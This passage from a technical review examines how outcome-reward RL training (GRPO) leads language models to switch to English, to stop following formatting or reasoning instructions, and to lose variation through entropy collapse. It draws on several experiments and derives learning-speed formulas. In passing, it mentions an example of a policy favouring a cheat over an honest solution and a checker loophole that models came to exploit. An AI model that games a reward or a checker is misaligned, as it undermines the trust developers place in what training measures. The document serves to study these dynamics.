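| Qwen, Thai | 37 | 9.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen, Ukrainian | 39 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

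A large English lead did not always cause a switch. Qwen's English lead was largest in Ukrainian, the language it kept most completely. The lead was almost as large in Japanese, Korean and Thai, but of these, Qwen switched to English only in Thai. Both models switched in the language where English words had been most common at the start.

Training thus seems to switch a model to English, even if it first answered mostly in the prompt's language, when English works better and the model already uses it often enough for training to reinforce it. English had its smallest lead on Chinese prompts, and both models kept answering those in Chinese. Qwen probably kept answering in Ukrainian for a different reason. English might have earned high reward there, but Qwen hardly ever sampled it, so this would be an example of freezing.

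The pattern comes from ten single runs, and nobody predicted it. English accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how much a model would gain by switching to English, because it may misunderstand a Ukrainian problem even if it reasons in English. A share of 9% English words does not mean that 9% of rollouts were in English, because models often used English for headings such as "Step 1" and for technical terms while writing the rest of the response in the prompt's language.

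OLMo was an extreme case, with English leads of 45 to 68 points. It switched to English in all five languages. By the end, the prompt's language made up 14.3% of words for Korean prompts and at most 2.3% for the others. Larger models differed in the same way. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model switched away from both Korean and Chinese, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept more than 90% of its words in the prompt's language.

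The researchers argue that the collapsed models solve more problems because they use their existing English reasoning. Before training, the larger OLMo model solved 35.8% of test problems only when they were in English, and training on Chinese prompts reduced this share to 9.9%. The researchers also point out that, after training, the model could solve in English 95.7% of the problems it solved in Chinese. This adds little support to their argument, because the share was already about 94% before training.

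### Harder problems in Korean

Whether Qwen keeps answering in Korean can depend on the problems it is trained on. After 2,000 steps of training on Korean GSM8K alone, it still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean on the GSM8K test. In a separate run that also included 7,000 harder problems, the figure was 14.5%. On the more difficult MATH-500 test, the Korean share was 86.5% in the first run and 2.1% in the second.

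| Training problems | GSM8K accuracy | Korean words on GSM8K | MATH-500 accuracy | Korean words on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K only | 43.1% | 94.0% | 27.1% | 86.5% |
| GSM8K and harder problems | 47.5% | 14.5% | 46.7% | 2.1% |

The researchers conclude that harder problems increase the benefit of reasoning in English, but the added problems also differ from GSM8K in content, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Training on these problems in Korean does not seem to be enough to make the model stop using Korean. After supervised fine-tuning on Korean solutions to the same combined set, Qwen still used 96.8% Korean words on GSM8K and 94.5% on MATH-500. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 30.9%, well below that of the model that had switched to English.

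The switch also affected questions outside mathematics. On a Korean general-knowledge test, the model trained on GSM8K alone used 71.6% Korean words, and the one trained on the harder mix used 23.4%. The second model was only 1.9 points more accurate. A habit reinforced because it helps with difficult mathematics can therefore appear in tasks where it helps little.

### Keeping the prompt's language

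The researchers used Llama's Ukrainian run to compare methods of preventing the collapse. Some methods changed the reward, and others changed how the model sampled its rollouts. A sampling temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and a top-p of 0.8 restricts sampling to the most likely tokens that together have a probability of 80%.

| Change to the training | Accuracy on Ukrainian GSM8K | Ukrainian words | English words |
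|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 0.3% | 96.8% |
| Reward proportional to Ukrainian share | 62.5% | 81.6% | 16.4% |
| Bonus if at least half the words are Ukrainian | 62.1% | 85.0% | 11.9% |
| Replacement of mostly English rollouts | 63.8% | 88.0% | 13.0% |
| Top-p of 0.8 | 64.2% | 81.9% | 11.2% |
| Top-p of 0.6 | 63.5% | 80.6% | 15.0% |
| Temperature of 0.8 | 65.6% | 81.2% | 16.0% |
| Korean prompts added | 72.1% | 0.0% | 98.7% |
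| Korean, Chinese and English prompts added | 63.5% | 79.6% | 19.0% |

The proportional reward added as much as 0.5 to the score for correctness. If a Ukrainian response is correct 54% of the time and an English one 80% of the time, as in Llama's initial tests, their average rewards are 1.04 and 0.80. Ukrainian responses therefore earn more even though they are correct less often. In this simplified calculation, any language reward above 0.26 would reverse the incentive.

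Models that kept using Ukrainian under the language reward were 5 to 9 percentage points less accurate than the collapsed model, but still 8 to 12 points more accurate than before training. Roughly half to two thirds of the original gain therefore did not require a switch to English.

The sampling results are the most relevant to entropy. If the first token has a 95% chance of starting a Ukrainian response and a 5% chance of starting an English one, a temperature of 0.8 reduces the English chance to about 2.5%, and a top-p of 0.8 removes it. With fewer English rollouts to reinforce, the model keeps responding in Ukrainian. In the higher-entropy setting, the model found the more successful English responses and then drifted to English. More varied rollouts therefore don't protect a constraint when breaking it earns more reward.

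*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* varies these settings but does not measure token entropy alongside the word shares, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure it for their formats either. The experiments show that habits converge and that sampling matters, but not whether a fall in policy entropy came before or after the change in habit.

The same researchers also used GRPO to train a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which had already been trained for reasoning, on Korean problems to encourage it to reason in Korean. The Korean share of its words again fell steeply. Training a model on prompts in a language evidently does little to encourage it to reason in that language.

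Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, found a smaller average loss of accuracy from keeping the prompt's language. They trained nine models in up to eleven languages and gave correct answers a bonus either for reasoning in the prompt's language or for reasoning in English. On the training languages, accuracy was 1.3 to 4.1 points higher with the English bonus, depending on the model. The difference was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for languages such as French and Chinese. These figures compare two kinds of language reward, so they don't directly measure how much accuracy is lost by adding one to a correctness reward.

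The bonus also needed some rollouts in the required language to reinforce. Dobler and colleagues rewarded reasoning in the prompt's language only if the untrained model used that language in at least 2.5% of its reasoning. At that rate, if those responses are spread evenly over prompts, about 18% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one in the required language. With 64 prompts per step, that is about 12 groups.

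For a few training languages, Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemma 3 1B kept reasoning in the prompt's language even when English earned a bonus. Switching to English would probably have earned them more reward for correct answers as well as the bonus, since the models did better on benchmarks when the English reward changed their language. A shortage of English rollouts would explain why they didn't switch, because a bonus has no effect until a rollout earns it. Dobler and colleagues ran each condition only once, so some of these exceptions may be due to chance.

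### Habits that bring no extra reward

In the language experiments, English usually raised the chance of success, so one of the models in *Echo Chamber* is a cleaner example of a habit that doesn't affect reward. The researchers pretrained it only on TinyGSM, where each Python function starts with a docstring, a note that repeats the question. At first the model used two styles of quotation mark around the docstring, but it gradually settled on one. Python treats both styles the same, so the choice should not have affected correctness.

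We would expect this if a common habit reinforces itself, but it doesn't prove that explanation. One style may have been more common in solutions that were correct for other reasons, and could have spread with them, like the traits that Soubki and colleagues studied.

Mathematics models often put the final result in a box, which makes it easy for a program to find. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), the default checker accepted the last number in a response if there was no box, so a response could earn the reward without one. Some models gradually stopped boxing their answers, mainly in long runs and at high learning rates, and rarely elsewhere. A checker that required the box prevented this without lowering accuracy.

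Leaving out the box therefore seems to have brought no lasting benefit, but in some runs the models still stopped using it. The frequency of a habit can change even when the habit doesn't affect reward, and a run that appears stable may be too short to show the change. Checking the habit also took little effort here, because the requirement did not compete with correctness.

Sullivan and Koller found that separate training runs, starting from the same model and using the same data, developed different ways of writing. Chance differences between rollouts could cause this when several ways of writing work equally well.

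They also prove that an outcome reward permits unlimited language drift, since the text before the answer can change without changing the expected reward. This doesn't show that training will cause drift. Another theorem states that limiting drift also limits the highest expected reward a model can reach. But their definition of drift covers the final answer as well as the reasoning, so a model can "drift" by becoming more certain of the correct answer while still reasoning in Ukrainian. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that keeping the user's language must reduce accuracy. Any loss of accuracy has to be measured in experiments such as those with Llama.

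### An explicit instruction and entropy in the same run

In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) recorded both entropy and compliance with explicit language instructions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 18,000 mathematics questions in ten languages. For each question, they sampled one rollout with no language instruction and four others, each with an instruction to reason in a randomly chosen language. The reward depended on a correct answer and a basic response format, but not on the language.

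Compliance was high at first and gradually declined. By the fifth epoch, the model reasoned mostly in English, whatever language the prompt requested. The compliance score understates this shift because Wu and colleagues counted the rollout without an instruction as compliant, and some instructions asked for English. A model that always used English would still have an expected score of (1 + 4 × 0.1)/5 = 28%.

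Policy entropy also fell steadily during training. It started well above that of an ordinary GRPO run on the same questions, dropped below it and later reached a similar level. Entropy and compliance declined in the same run, and breaking the instruction became the dominant habit. This agrees with the claim about entropy collapse, but it doesn't establish the direction of causation. Switching to English could itself lower entropy if the model's English is more predictable than its Thai or Swahili.

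The rollouts without a language instruction give a more detailed picture. For Thai and Bengali questions, the model's reasoning languages changed as follows:

| Stage of training | Thai questions | Bengali questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 59.2% Chinese, 40.8% Thai | 90.0% English, 8.4% Chinese, 1.6% Bengali |
| After epoch 1 | 82.4% Chinese, 17.2% English | 67.7% Chinese, 31.9% English |
| After epoch 2 | 71.8% English, 28.1% Chinese | 96.9% English, 2.7% Chinese |
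| After epoch 3 | 99.7% English | 99.8% English |
| After epoch 10 | 99.8% English | 99.9% English |

English won on Thai questions although it was not among the languages recorded before training. The model could learn to use it because other rollouts for the same questions had instructions to reason in English, and all prompts share the same weights. On Bengali questions, English started as the clear majority, fell to less than a third and then won. Predicting the winner from the majority after the first epoch would have been wrong for both sets of questions.

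Initial accuracy doesn't explain why English won either. Before training, responses in Chinese were on average more accurate than responses in English on a multilingual version of GSM8K. Wu and colleagues suggest that English eventually won because of an imbalance in the model's original training data or the way it divides text into tokens. The format reward may also have contributed, because it required at least 100 characters of reasoning. Chinese usually needs fewer characters than English for the same content, so short Chinese solutions could have missed the threshold.

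After the model switched to reasoning in English, English's share stayed above 99.6% on both sets of questions from the third epoch to the tenth, even though the model's accuracy on English test problems peaked around the fifth epoch and then declined.

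## What instruction-following tests of reasoning models show

Reasoning models often break simple instructions about layout, length or language. Entropy collapse would explain low scores on such instructions if it froze compliance at a low rate, but the model may also have never learned to comply, or may lose track of the instruction while it reasons. Much of the evidence comes from two 2025 benchmarks, both of which tested models that developers have since replaced.

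### Constraints on mathematics problems

Fu and colleagues tested 23 reasoning models on the 420 prompts of MathIF. Equal numbers of prompts had one, two and three constraints, and a response counted as compliant only if it followed all of them. The best model, Qwen3-14B, complied on 50.7% of prompts, and the weakest, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, on 7.6%. Compliance also varied with the problem, as Qwen3-32B complied on 73.3% of grade-school problems but only 18.3% of AIME problems.

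Scores for finished models can't show what training changed, so Fu and colleagues also trained four smaller models. They used 18,000 correct solutions from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, for supervised fine-tuning. They used GRPO with an outcome reward for reinforcement learning, either after fine-tuning or directly on the base model. The table shows the share of MathIF prompts on which each model complied.

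| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then GRPO | GRPO only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 7.9% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 7.9% | 7.1% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 7.9% |

All four models rarely complied even before training. Only Qwen2.5-7B complied often enough to show a large drop, from 67 prompts to 44 with GRPO alone and to 33 with fine-tuning alone. The other three each complied on two to eight fewer prompts after GRPO alone, which could be chance. After fine-tuning, GRPO changed the count by at most three prompts in any model. This stability is consistent with freezing, but it could also occur if compliance had no effect on reward.

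Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning, and therefore without an outcome reward, can also reduce compliance. The reasoning model s1-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned this way, scored 58.0% on IFEval, compared with 81.0% for the original.

### Instructions about the reasoning text

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions about the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Each of its 300 questions came with one of six instructions: use a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write in JSON (a structured data format), write only in capitals, or avoid commas. Average compliance across six open models was 15.6%, and the best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, reached 25.0%. When the same instructions applied to an explanation in the visible response, average compliance was 57.3%. The models could evidently follow many of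 these instructions, but they rarely did so while reasoning.

The results differed greatly between instructions. No model followed the instructions to reason in JSON or in capitals. All six scored above 27% on the language instructions, but 14 of those 52 prompts asked for English, so a model that always reasoned in English would have scored 27%. DeepSeek-R1 followed every language instruction, possibly because its developer had rewarded language consistency during training.

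Even a score of zero doesn't show that compliance is frozen. Only 47 questions asked for JSON, and a model that complied 6% of the time could still fail all of them. If it complied at that rate on every prompt, about 40% of groups of eight rollouts would still contain both compliant and noncompliant responses.

The models followed instructions less often on harder question sets. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a set and its compliance there averaged 0.78, and it stayed positive after Kwon and colleagues controlled for reasoning length. However, these correlations are imprecise because each model was tested on only five question sets.

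Kwon and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples whose reasoning they had rewritten to follow the instruction. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. The model had never produced capitals-only reasoning in the test before, but now did so in 35% of the relevant responses. Another 715 examples raised overall compliance to 44% but lowered accuracy to 68%.

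Results from 2026 show that a model's score depends heavily on the test. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen et al., 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B complied on 43.8% of MathIF prompts but only 13% on ReasonIF. The same model scores 90.2% on instruction following in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026), and the newer DeepSeek-V3.1 scores 92.5%. The tests use different constraints and scoring, so a high score on one doesn't mean the problem has disappeared. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) reports that models follow instructions about their reasoning text less as they get more reinforcement learning.

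Yakovleva and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO and a reward for compliance, which raised its ReasonIF score from 13% to 64%. Compliance therefore probably still varied on some of the training prompts before this training.

### Distance, attention and training examples

A rival explanation is that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. Fu and colleagues sorted three models' responses by reasoning length and found lower compliance in those with longer reasoning. This comparison is weak evidence because models also reason longer on hard problems. In a more direct test, they appended "Wait" whenever a 1.5-billion-parameter model was about to stop reasoning. The share of constraints the model followed on grade-school problems fell steadily as they went from two extensions to eight.

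They also varied the maximum rollout length while training the same model with GRPO. Before this training, the model complied on 17.1% of prompts. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, compliance rose to 19.1%, but accuracy on mathematics tests fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, compliance fell to 14.3% and accuracy rose to 39.8%.

Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%, while the share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so it was able to comply on many prompts where it had failed. But the repetition changed the prompt, and the model's chance of complying with the original wording of those prompts could still be close to zero.

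A related explanation is that the model pays less attention to the instruction after reasoning. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with and without a request to reason step by step. Accuracy on IFEval fell in 13 of 14 models when they reasoned first, including a drop from 75.2% to 59.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Since the comparison involved no further training, freezing can't explain the drop.

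To measure attention, Li and colleagues identified the set *C* of prompt tokens that state the constraints. Inside a language model, each new token assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights add up to one. If *a*ⱼ is the weight on token *j*, averaged over the parallel attention units in a layer, the constraint attention is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j$$

The drop in this quantity is its average over the answer's tokens without reasoning minus its average with reasoning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the average drop was larger in cases where reasoning reduced compliance than in cases where reasoning improved it.

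Part of any such drop in attention is automatic, because the weights must spread over a longer text. If a model spread its attention evenly, going from 500 to 1,500 tokens of context would cut the weight on each token to a third. The difference between successes and failures is better evidence, but it's still a correlation. Li and colleagues also found no meaningful relationship between reasoning length and compliance, which conflicts with the simplest version of the distance explanation. Their manual review of responses suggests that when models reasoned, they often focused on content and neglected simple rules, or added helpful remarks that broke them.

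The third possibility is that the supervised fine-tuning examples rarely included reasoning that obeyed an instruction. A model trained on thousands of solutions in English prose, and none in JSON, may write prose regardless of the prompt. This would explain why s1-32B lost compliance without reinforcement learning, and why a few hundred compliant examples helped GPT-OSS-20B. This cause can also combine with freezing, if fine-tuning makes compliance so rare that reinforcement learning almost never samples it.

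### What repeated answers would reveal

The explanations make different predictions about many answers to the same prompt, and about how those answers change during reinforcement learning:

| Explanation | Answers to one prompt | Change during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Nearly all obey, or nearly all break the constraint | Prompts with mixed compliance become uniform |
| Weaker influence of the instruction, through distance or attention | Some obey and some break it | Compliance may fall as reasoning lengthens, but many prompts stay mixed |
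| No compliant examples in fine-tuning | Nearly all break it | Prompts are already uniform at the start |

If every response breaks a constraint at the end of training, that doesn't establish freezing without an earlier measurement. A weakened instruction can also make every response fail when each one has many chances to break the constraint, as with a ban on commas. The number of commas would still vary between responses, so a test should count violations as well as record whether each response complied.

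A benchmark with one answer per prompt can't show whether a model complies some of the time on every prompt, or always on some prompts and never on others. Every overall score in MathIF corresponds to a whole number of its 420 prompts, as expected if each prompt got a single response. Sixteen answers per prompt would be nearly enough to tell the two cases apart. If a model scored 25% because it complied 25% of the time on every prompt, all 16 answers would fail on only about 1% of prompts, compared with 75% if compliance were all or nothing.

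Li and colleagues' results are even less informative on this point because they set the sampling temperature to zero, so the model always chose its most likely token. Under this setting, a model that assigns a 40% probability to starting a list and 60% to starting a paragraph will start a paragraph every time. Its behaviour would look fixed even though it would vary considerably during training.

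Kwon and colleagues gave models a second attempt after a failure, along with a message that the reasoning had not followed the instructions. Compliance rose by an average of 16.6 percentage points, but some of this could come from trying again. If a prompt has compliance rate *p*, an independent second attempt after each failure adds *p*(1 − *p*), which is the compliance variation. A rate of 15.6% on every prompt would add 13 points without any feedback, whereas fully frozen compliance, where a model always or never complies on a given prompt, would add none. A second attempt without the message would have separated the two effects. They also point out that models often reasoned more briefly the second time, which made the word limit easier to meet.

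A proper test would sample many responses to each prompt, using the same prompts at successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model). It should start before supervised fine-tuning, so that behavior learned from the fine-tuning examples isn't mistaken for an effect of reinforcement learning. Recording policy entropy and response length at the same checkpoints would show whether compliance became uniform as entropy fell or declined as the reasoning grew longer.

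### Repeated answers before and after mathematics training

Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, ran an experiment close to this test. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems with an outcome reward. Before and after training, they sampled 32 responses to each prompt in IFEval and IFBench, which has less familiar constraints. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

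| Model and test | Average compliance | Prompts with at least one compliant response in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, IFEval | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

The models complied more often on average, but they succeeded at least once on fewer prompts. An ordinary benchmark would have shown only the improvement. Many prompts that had mixed results before training had 32 successes or 32 failures after it. For Qwen3-8B-Base on IFEval, the share of prompts with at least one success fell by 9.8 points, a net loss of about 53 of the 541 prompts.

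This pattern fits freezing better than a general weakening of instructions, which should have lowered average compliance. It also appeared on prompts outside the training set. GRPO never compared compliant and violating answers to these prompts, so changes in the shared weights must have made the answers more uniform. On IFEval, the token probabilities of the trained and original models differed about 24 to 28 times as much at the first token of the response as in its later parts. The first token is often a decision token for layout or language.

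The result doesn't prove that compliance had frozen or that entropy collapse was the cause. If all 32 responses to a prompt failed, the compliance rate for that prompt could still be as high as 9%, at the 95% confidence level. Wei and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, which reduces variation between responses. They trained each model only once and compared token distributions instead of tracking policy entropy.

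A separate comparison used 16 sampled responses to each of 290 MathIF and ReasonIF prompts. Mathematics training raised Qwen3-8B-Base's share of correct answers on MathIF from 35.9% to 47.2%, but compliance barely changed, from 25.0% to 25.3%. On ReasonIF, correctness rose from 46.7% to 52.2% and compliance went from 23.9% to 23.5%.

Before training, 37.6% of compliant MathIF responses were correct, compared with 35.3% of violating ones. On ReasonIF, the shares were 45.6% and 47.0%. These small differences suggest that the constraints were close to reward-neutral, but the figures are totals over all prompts, so opposite effects on different prompts could cancel out. If the constraints were nearly neutral, average compliance could stay constant even if entropy collapse had not frozen it. A constant average could also hide polarisation like that found on IFEval, because Wei and colleagues report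 only averages for these two benchmarks, not how the 16 responses to each prompt divided.

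## Why a settled behaviour is hard to reverse, and what reverses it

The claim's third premise is that training can't change the compliance rate once rollouts no longer vary in compliance. This is hard to test while the constraint is unrewarded, since the rate might also stay the same because obeying the constraint and breaking it earn the same reward. If a developer notices the bullet points late in training and adds a reward for leaving them out, the reward then favours compliance, and only a shortage of compliant rollouts can keep the rate from rising.

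If compliance is all that the reward checks, GRPO learns only from mixed groups. For a prompt with compliance rate *p*, the probability that a group of eight is mixed is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

| Compliance rate | Groups of eight that are mixed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 95% or 5% | 34% |
| 99% or 1% | 7.7% |
| 99.9% or 0.1% | 0.8% |

Swapping *p* and 1 − *p* leaves the formula unchanged, so a rare violation is as hard to train away as rare compliance is to train in. If a model uses bullet points in one answer out of a thousand, penalising them provides almost no training signal.

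### How long a reversal takes

The share of mixed groups doesn't tell us how fast the rate moves, because this also depends on the update rule. Treat the layout as a choice between two options with one logit each, and let the reward be 1 for compliance and 0 for a violation. With learning rate η, the ordinary softmax gradient raises the compliant logit by η*p*(1 − *p*) per step and lowers the other by the same amount. The log-odds of compliance, *L*, therefore change at the rate

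$$\frac{dL}{dt} = 2\eta\,p(1-p)$$

Let *K* be the initial odds against compliance, which are 9 for a rate of 10% and 999 for a rate of 0.1%. Since 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) equals 2 + *e*ᴸ + *e*⁻ᴸ, integrating up to *L* = 0 gives the time to reach 50%:

$$T = \frac{K - 1/K + 2\ln K}{2\eta}$$

Under the replicator equation, the log-odds rise at the constant rate η, and the time is ln *K*/η. If the softmax update divides advantages by the standard deviation of the reward, √(*p*(1 − *p*)), the rate becomes 2η√(*p*(1 − *p*)) and the time is (√*K* − 1/√*K*)/η. With η = 0.1 and very large samples, the three rules compare as follows:

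| Update rule | Steps from 10% to 50% | Steps from 0.1% to 50% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | 22 | 69 | 3 |
| Softmax gradient, divided advantages | 27 | 316 | 12 |
| Softmax gradient, undivided advantages | 66 | 5,064 | 76 |

If the starting rate is ten times lower, the replicator takes only about 23 more steps, whereas the plain softmax gradient takes about ten times as many steps as it did at the higher rate, because it contains the factor *p*.

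The ratio of 12 is too low for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation within each group of rollouts. At a compliance rate of 0.1%, the overall standard deviation is about 0.032, and dividing by it would magnify the update 32 times. But in a group of eight that contains both compliant and non-compliant rollouts, the standard deviation is at least 0.33, so division magnifies the update at most three times. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, training takes about 32 steps from a compliance rate of 10% and 1,930 from 0.1%, a ratio of about 60.

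Very large groups don't help much if the reward still includes correctness. Suppose correctness and compliance each earn one point, and half of the answers are correct regardless of layout. While compliance is rare, nearly all the variation in reward comes from correctness, so the standard deviation stays near 0.5 and the ratio is again about 60.

Eliminating rare violations altogether takes even longer. Under the plain softmax gradient, reducing bulleted answers from 0.1% to 0.01% takes about 45,000 steps, nine times as many as raising compliance from 0.1% to 50%.

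These times assume that every update contains compliant rollouts in proportion to their probability. In a real run, nothing pushes the model towards compliance until it samples its first compliant rollout. At a compliance rate of 0.1%, a single prompt needs about 125 groups of eight on average before one contains both compliant and non-compliant rollouts. If each step covers 64 prompts that share the relevant weights, the average wait is only about 2.5 steps. At a rate of one in a million it is about 1,950 steps, and a higher learning rate doesn't shorten it. Meanwhile, updates from other rollouts keep changing the weights and can lower the compliance rate further.

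### Vanishing gradients and traps

The slow start is a known problem in reinforcement learning. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt is small whenever the model's answers to it earn nearly equal rewards. If *V* is the expected reward for the prompt and σ is the standard deviation of the reward, then

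$$\lVert\nabla V\rVert \le 6\,L_{\text{out}}\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

where *L*ₒᵤₜ is the length of the output and γ measures how strongly the logits respond to the weights. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound, so the gradient can vanish however much the model still has to gain. Nor do the answers have to be alike, since differently worded solutions that all use bullet points have a σ of zero under a compliance reward.

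The bound is loose for our example. As compliance falls from 50% to 0.1%, σ^(2/3) shrinks by a factor of about six, while the softmax gradient shrinks by a factor of 250. Razin and colleagues also proved that, for a simplified linear model, the time to learn the correct answer grows at least as fast as 1/σ². With a compliance reward, σ² is *p*(1 − *p*), so this is roughly 1/*p* when *p* is small, the same scaling as for the plain softmax gradient above.

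They also separated the effect of the vanishing gradient from the difficulty of finding good answers by chance. They trained small networks to classify images or sentence pairs, tasks with few enough possible answers to calculate the gradient exactly. Earlier training had made the correct answer very unlikely for some examples. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training did so quickly. More thorough sampling would therefore not have solved the problem. The language models in the study, GPT-2 and T5-base, are old and small, and they were trained with PPO, which, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the spread of rewards within a group.

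The best answer can also grow more slowly at first than a more common one, as in Geodesic's example of the honest solution and the cheat. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and start with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. These could stand for a correct answer without bullet points, a correct answer with them, and a wrong answer. The average reward is 0.149, so the logit of the best action rises at 0.01 × 0.851 = 0.0085 and that of the second best at 0.05 × 0.751 = 0.038, more than four times as fast. Probability moves from the wrong answer mostly to the bulleted one, which then dominates, and the policy needed more than 7,000 updates to escape that state. Thus, even when compliance earns a small bonus, learning to solve the problem can at first favour a correct answer that doesn't comply.

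Mei and Osband recount earlier proofs that the softmax gradient eventually finds the best action but can take exponentially long to escape a bad starting point. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) derives a minimum size for the gradient when training includes an entropy bonus. This minimum is proportional to the probability of the rarest action, so the guarantee is weakest when an action has almost disappeared. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls the same two problems "damping" (slow convergence) and a "gravity well" (sensitivity to the starting point).

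The trap comes from the update rule, so a different rule can weaken it. Mei and Osband multiply each action's contribution to the update by a gate that depends on the action's advantage and rarity. Rare successes keep most of their weight, while rare failures lose most of theirs. If failures are left out altogether, the proven escape time grows only with the logarithm of the initial imbalance between the dominant action and the best one. The proofs cover policies with separate logits, and in a counterexample from the paper, shared weights leave the policy stuck at a poor compromise. Still, in a test on handwritten digits, a small neural network recovered from bad starting points faster with the gated rule than with the ordinary one.

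### Rare actions that become rarer

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, directly controlled how rare a useful action was. They pretrained small language models, mostly with 10.7 million parameters, on 9 million text games in which an agent must get past obstacles such as a locked chest. The usual tool, such as a key, works 80% of the time. In 5% of cases, the lock has changed, so the key never works but another tool, such as a hammer, does. After two failures with the key, switching to the hammer is the better bet. The researchers set how common this early switch was by altering the games in the pretraining data. They then trained the models with GRPO and rewarded only success in the game.

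When the switch appeared in one in 23 relevant decisions in the pretraining data, most runs learned to make it. When it appeared in one in 232 or less often, none of 90 runs did, and training cut the small probability the models gave the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The key worked most of the time and kept earning rewards, while the hammer was hardly ever tried. The hammer was at least the better choice when the switch was needed. Complying with an unrewarded constraint has no such advantage, so a developer who waits before adding a reward for it may find compliance rarer than it was at the start.

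The outcome was nearly all or nothing. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch to the new tool on none of the nine obstacle-tool pairs tested, 53 learned to switch on all nine, and 19 fell in between. In one run, the model never tried the new tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The model had evidently learned a general rule from the other obstacles. Compliance that looks fixed on one prompt could change in the same way, through prompts on which the model still sometimes complies.

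Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used the untrained model to predict which runs would learn the switch. The best predictor was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. Runs with about 10 such groups had a 10% chance of learning the switch, rising to 50% with about 35 groups and 90% with about 80. Models that had failed to learn a switch seen in one of 232 decisions should therefore have learned it with more training. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it, compared with a prediction of 15.1.

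One continuous run succeeded nine times in ten, but splitting the same budget into eight fresh starts from the original model reduced this to three in ten, because each restart discarded the progress made so far. With the number of attempts held constant, groups of 4 or 16 succeeded in nine runs out of ten and groups of 256 in only one. The average-update calculation doesn't predict this effect of group size, because it gives a rare action about the same total push whatever the group size. It also predicts that dividing advantages by the standard deviation will speed up learning, but doing so raised the number of successful groups needed by about half. The calculation explains why rare behaviours grow slowly, but it doesn't reliably identify the best settings.

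The threshold of 35 is specific to this puzzle world and its training recipe. The largest model had 85 million parameters, and the researchers could not repeat the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, because that model didn't play complete games reliably enough.

### Too much supervised training

A model can lose variation before reinforcement learning begins. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for between 1 and 5.8 passes (epochs) through 5,000 programming problems. They then trained each version with GRPO for 400 steps. Longer fine-tuning raised the share of successful single attempts from 15.1% to 18.7%, but it lowered the entropy of the first token from 0.227 to 0.120 nats. The model with the highest single-attempt success rate before reinforcement learning did worst after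 it, solving at its peak 48.1% of the test problems within ten attempts, compared with 80.6% for the model fine-tuned for one epoch.

The formula for mixed groups also applies here, with the success rate in place of the compliance rate. Aphale and Liu calculate that more than half of groups of eight are uniform once the success rate falls below 8.3%. In one run, the 5.8-epoch model's success rate had dropped to 2.0% by step 200, so about 85% of groups contained only failures. The model still partly recovered, and the share of problems it solved within ten attempts rose from 17.6% at step 200 to 33.1% at step 400.

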